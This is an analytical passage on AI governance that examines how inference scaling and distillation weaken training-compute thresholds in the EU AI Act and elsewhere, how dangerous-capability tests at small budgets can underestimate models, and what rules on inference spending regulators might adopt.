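| Compute that directly changes the model's parameters | Training a parent model for distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training an existing model whose parameters the developer builds on | Training reward models |
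| | Evaluations and exploratory research |

Compute used for reinforcement learning updates counts because they change the model's parameters, though the guidelines' annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. Compute used to generate the model's attempts during RLVR probably counts too, because providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

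The threshold therefore covers a good deal of inference, provided it happens during training, but distillation leaves a gap. A company could train a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, never release it, and then train a new, smaller model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly on solutions that took the large model 2 × 10²² FLOP to generate. The smaller model's total would be 5.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold, even if much of its skill came from the larger one. The Commission would have to notice the smaller model and designate it.

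An executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies its transparency requirements to firms based on the same threshold and a revenue test. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training compute, but not inference by users.

Some leading models now fall well below that threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.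 The company's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. As of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would reduce the number of regulated models, but it would also exempt more models that can become highly capable through long inference runs.

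### Can inference lift a model over the line?

Ord gives two reasons why inference scaling weakens these thresholds. The first is that a released model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Users could afford this for a few important tasks, though not for everything.

A second gap concerns training, where a developer can repeatedly distil the results of expensive inference into better models. In the EU this inference would count toward the compute threshold, but Ord notes that the AI Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market. The Commission, however, expects providers to notify it during training if they plan to sell the model there. The gap is therefore widest for models a company keeps for its own use. Ord suggests regulating whole companies and requiring them to disclose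 the abilities of their unreleased systems.

Ruiloba Portilla examined both arguments during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI's proposal depends heavily on compute thresholds. It would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP, ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP, and separately ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

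Extra tokens eventually stopped helping, and models with more training compute stayed ahead at every budget. Ruiloba Portilla therefore concludes that compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for what inference can add. The second argument is harder to answer because outsiders can't see whether a laboratory is running such a loop.

The measured exchange rates don't refute Ord's example, which replaces a 1,000-fold increase in training compute with a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute, a rate of 1.33 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training. For the same replacement, Ruiloba Portilla's published rate of 1.4 would require about 16,000 times more inference, while the corrected rate of 1.16 would require only about 3,000 times more, so the correction, if anything, strengthens Ord's case.

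The compute needed for very long answers isn't much of an obstacle. Under the compute-optimal rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters. If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, one that is 10,000 times longer takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run uses enough compute to generate about 55 million of these long answers.

Inference compute can replace training compute only over a limited range. In the 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, only repeated attempts could replace three orders of magnitude of training, and only when answers were easy to check. Ord's example is therefore plausible for someone with a proof checker or a working test of an exploit, but not for most tasks. Ruiloba Portilla's data can't settle this because it leaves out repeated attempts, the technique with the widest range. The number of tokens at which scores peak has also generally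 grown over time.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a threshold can serve two different purposes. One is to identify the most capable models, which still works if inference improves every model and their ranking stays roughly the same. The EU's rules have this purpose, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models. The other is to guarantee that no model below the threshold is dangerous, as MIRI's proposed ban requires. Extra inference can make a model below the threshold dangerous even if the ranking doesn't change. Anthropic's disclosure is a problem for both purposes, because differences in training efficiency can also change the ranking.

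A regulator could try to restore the guarantee by lowering the line. If users can multiply inference compute by k and the exchange rate is ε, the new threshold is

new threshold = old threshold / k^(1/ε)

For an old threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives:

| Extra inference compute | ε = 1 | ε = 1.16 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
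| 1,000 times | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²³ |

The formula applies only while extra inference still helps, so the bottom row is probably too strict for most tasks. But even the middle row puts the threshold near 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission treats as typical for a model with a billion parameters and uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. A threshold that low would cover so many models that it would no longer save regulators much work.

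Ord suggests a compromise, with one threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use a lot of inference. That made more sense when reasoning models were unusual. Now that most leading models reason at length, the lower threshold would in practice be the only one that mattered.

### Tests for $100 and attackers with $10 million

Regulators can rely less on training compute if they have good tests of dangerous abilities. Ord notes that the AI Act allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, but that SB 53 does not. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models also requires developers to account for inference compute, though they may comply with the Act by other adequate means.

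Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that safety tests have the same weakness as the thresholds. The tests typically use less than $100 of inference, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Brown wants developers to plot performance against compute or time and project the curve to larger budgets. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also calls for companies to update their preparedness frameworks to cover "realistic high-compute use". These frameworks are the policies that set out which risks companies test for and how they respond.

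Evaluators have to project capability at the largest budgets because nobody can run full tests there. Five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $5 billion at $10 million per run, but at most $500,000 at $1,000 per run, which a large developer can afford.

But a projection over five orders of magnitude can be very imprecise. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks at $1, 20% at $10 and 30% at $100, with a different sample of 100 tasks at each budget. A straight line through these points reaches 80% at $10 million. With samples of that size, chance alone gives this projection a 95% range from about 46% to the maximum of 100%. Extending the tests to $10,000 would make the slope more precise and leave only three orders of magnitude to project.

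The trend may also change at larger budgets. A projection from GLM-5.2's early progress on The Last Ones would have been too high, because the model stalled after step 11. Tests with small budgets can also produce estimates that are too low, since a model scores zero on tasks that it can solve only with a large budget, as with some of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Notes on Brown's lecture, published as Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, add that parallel attempts may repeat the same mistake, in which case an estimate that treats them as independent would exaggerate what a large budget can achieve.

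Very long runs are even harder to test. Brown imagines a model with a trillion-token context that works for months. The only way to know how it would behave after a month is to run it for a month, however much money the tester has. A shorter test may miss problems that appear only late, such as the model gradually losing track of its instructions. Developers would have to delay the release, restrict how long customers can run the model, or release it without testing it at full length.

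Expensive tests also give defenders time to prepare for abilities that will later become cheap. Brown describes large-scale inference as a window into the future, because an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. The cost of established capabilities typically falls only five- to tenfold a year, and at that rate the same 10,000-fold drop would take four to six years. Even so, a test at $10,000 shows roughly what $100 will buy in two to three years.

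Evaluation practice has begun to change. AISI now runs models with large budgets on tasks from cybersecurity to healthcare, and the study by McFadyen and colleagues is part of that work. ARC Prize reports the cost per task alongside scores, and Irregular reports the cost per success. Companies often publish scores at several effort settings, but those settings cover only the early part of the curve Brown is concerned about.

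### The Deep Think release

In early 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, its parallel reasoning mode, without safety results. The blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* describes the dispute that followed. Critics objected that Deep Think's jump in ability, to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, called for a published safety assessment. Google replied that the new version did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It had done extra safety testing anyway and promised to share the results shortly.

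Brown thought the critics had missed the main problem, which was that tests of the underlying model should have covered scaffolds and heavier inference spending from the start. Anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for more inference could already go well beyond Deep Think. Brown suggested measuring what a model could achieve with $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. If developers did this routinely, a product like Deep Think would add little risk beyond giving casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

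The post's author accepted this only for scaffolds that outsiders could already match. A better scaffold needs its own tests, because much of the difficulty of using $1,000 of inference well is working out how. Once a company sells a system that does this automatically, an attacker with the money no longer needs the expertise. This argument seems right, and GPT-6 Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 scores with OpenAI's scaffold support it.

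Contrary to what both sides had assumed, Deep Think was a way of running a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without it. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, an earlier preview of Deep Think cost 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and raised the score from 31.1% to 45.1%, a gain of 7 points per tenfold increase in spending. Moving from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 46 points, and Deep Think added another 7.5. In later safety reports, Google found that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after allowing for its higher cost.

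The case therefore supports both Brown's proposal and the critics' complaint. A capability curve for Gemini 3.1 Pro would have covered most of what Deep Think could do, but customers got access to Deep Think before they could see any such assessment. Without the curve, outsiders also couldn't tell whether better performance came from a new model or a larger inference budget.

### Rules for inference itself

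If capability depends on spending, regulators could try to regulate the spending. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, makes three proposals to supplement the EU's rules:

- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget available for each call to a model, and auditors could check this against the provider's logs.
- Developers would test dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they offer.
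- Providers of high-risk applications would keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors.

Caparelli Piochi's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. R1 is a good example of a strong reasoning model below the threshold, but o1 also reasons at length, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 made up for less training with more inference.

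The second proposal is the most useful of the three and is close to Brown's. The first has a serious weakness. Limiting each call does little to limit a whole task, since an agent can make hundreds of calls and a user can start many agents. Caparelli Piochi recognises this, and also that the declaration can't bind people who run open-weight models themselves. For those models, the developer could only publish the information with the weights.

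A threshold on inference compute per task would deal with long runs more directly, but regulators would struggle to set it. Caparelli Piochi warns that total inference can far exceed training compute, which is true of a popular model's total use but not of a typical task. For a model with 100 billion parameters, even a 10-billion-token run takes only 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/600 of the training compute in the earlier example. A threshold low enough to catch such runs would also catch ordinary commercial work, such as rebuilding a large program. Attackers could stay under it by splitting parallel attempts among several accounts or companies.

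Cloud companies are an obvious place to look for dangerous use because most people rent the chips they need, but these companies can spot a large training run more easily than a large inference run. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation the Commission uses in its examples, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run takes about 2,600 H100 chips for 90 days. The 10-billion-token run would take a single eight-H100 server about six days. It might take several times longer in practice, because generating tokens one at a time uses chips less efficiently, but it would still look like any other small customer's work.

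Ord expects know-your-customer rules, monitoring of data centres and export controls on chips to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI as inference matters more, because inference doesn't need one enormous data centre and many more companies can supply it. Know-your-customer rules could still help investigators trace an attack afterwards.

Limits on chips suited to inference, such as those with fast memory, would restrict large-scale use more than a single task. A country with half as many chips can run half as many AI workers or search half as much software for flaws, but it can still put a few thousand chips on its most important problem. Brown considers inference capacity an undervalued strategic advantage, which is a reason for governments to care about the total number of chips even if they can't see how customers use each one.

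OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements instead of compute. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would apply to a developer that reached the same loss with better algorithms and less compute. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It doesn't reflect longer reasoning either. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated them as equally capable.
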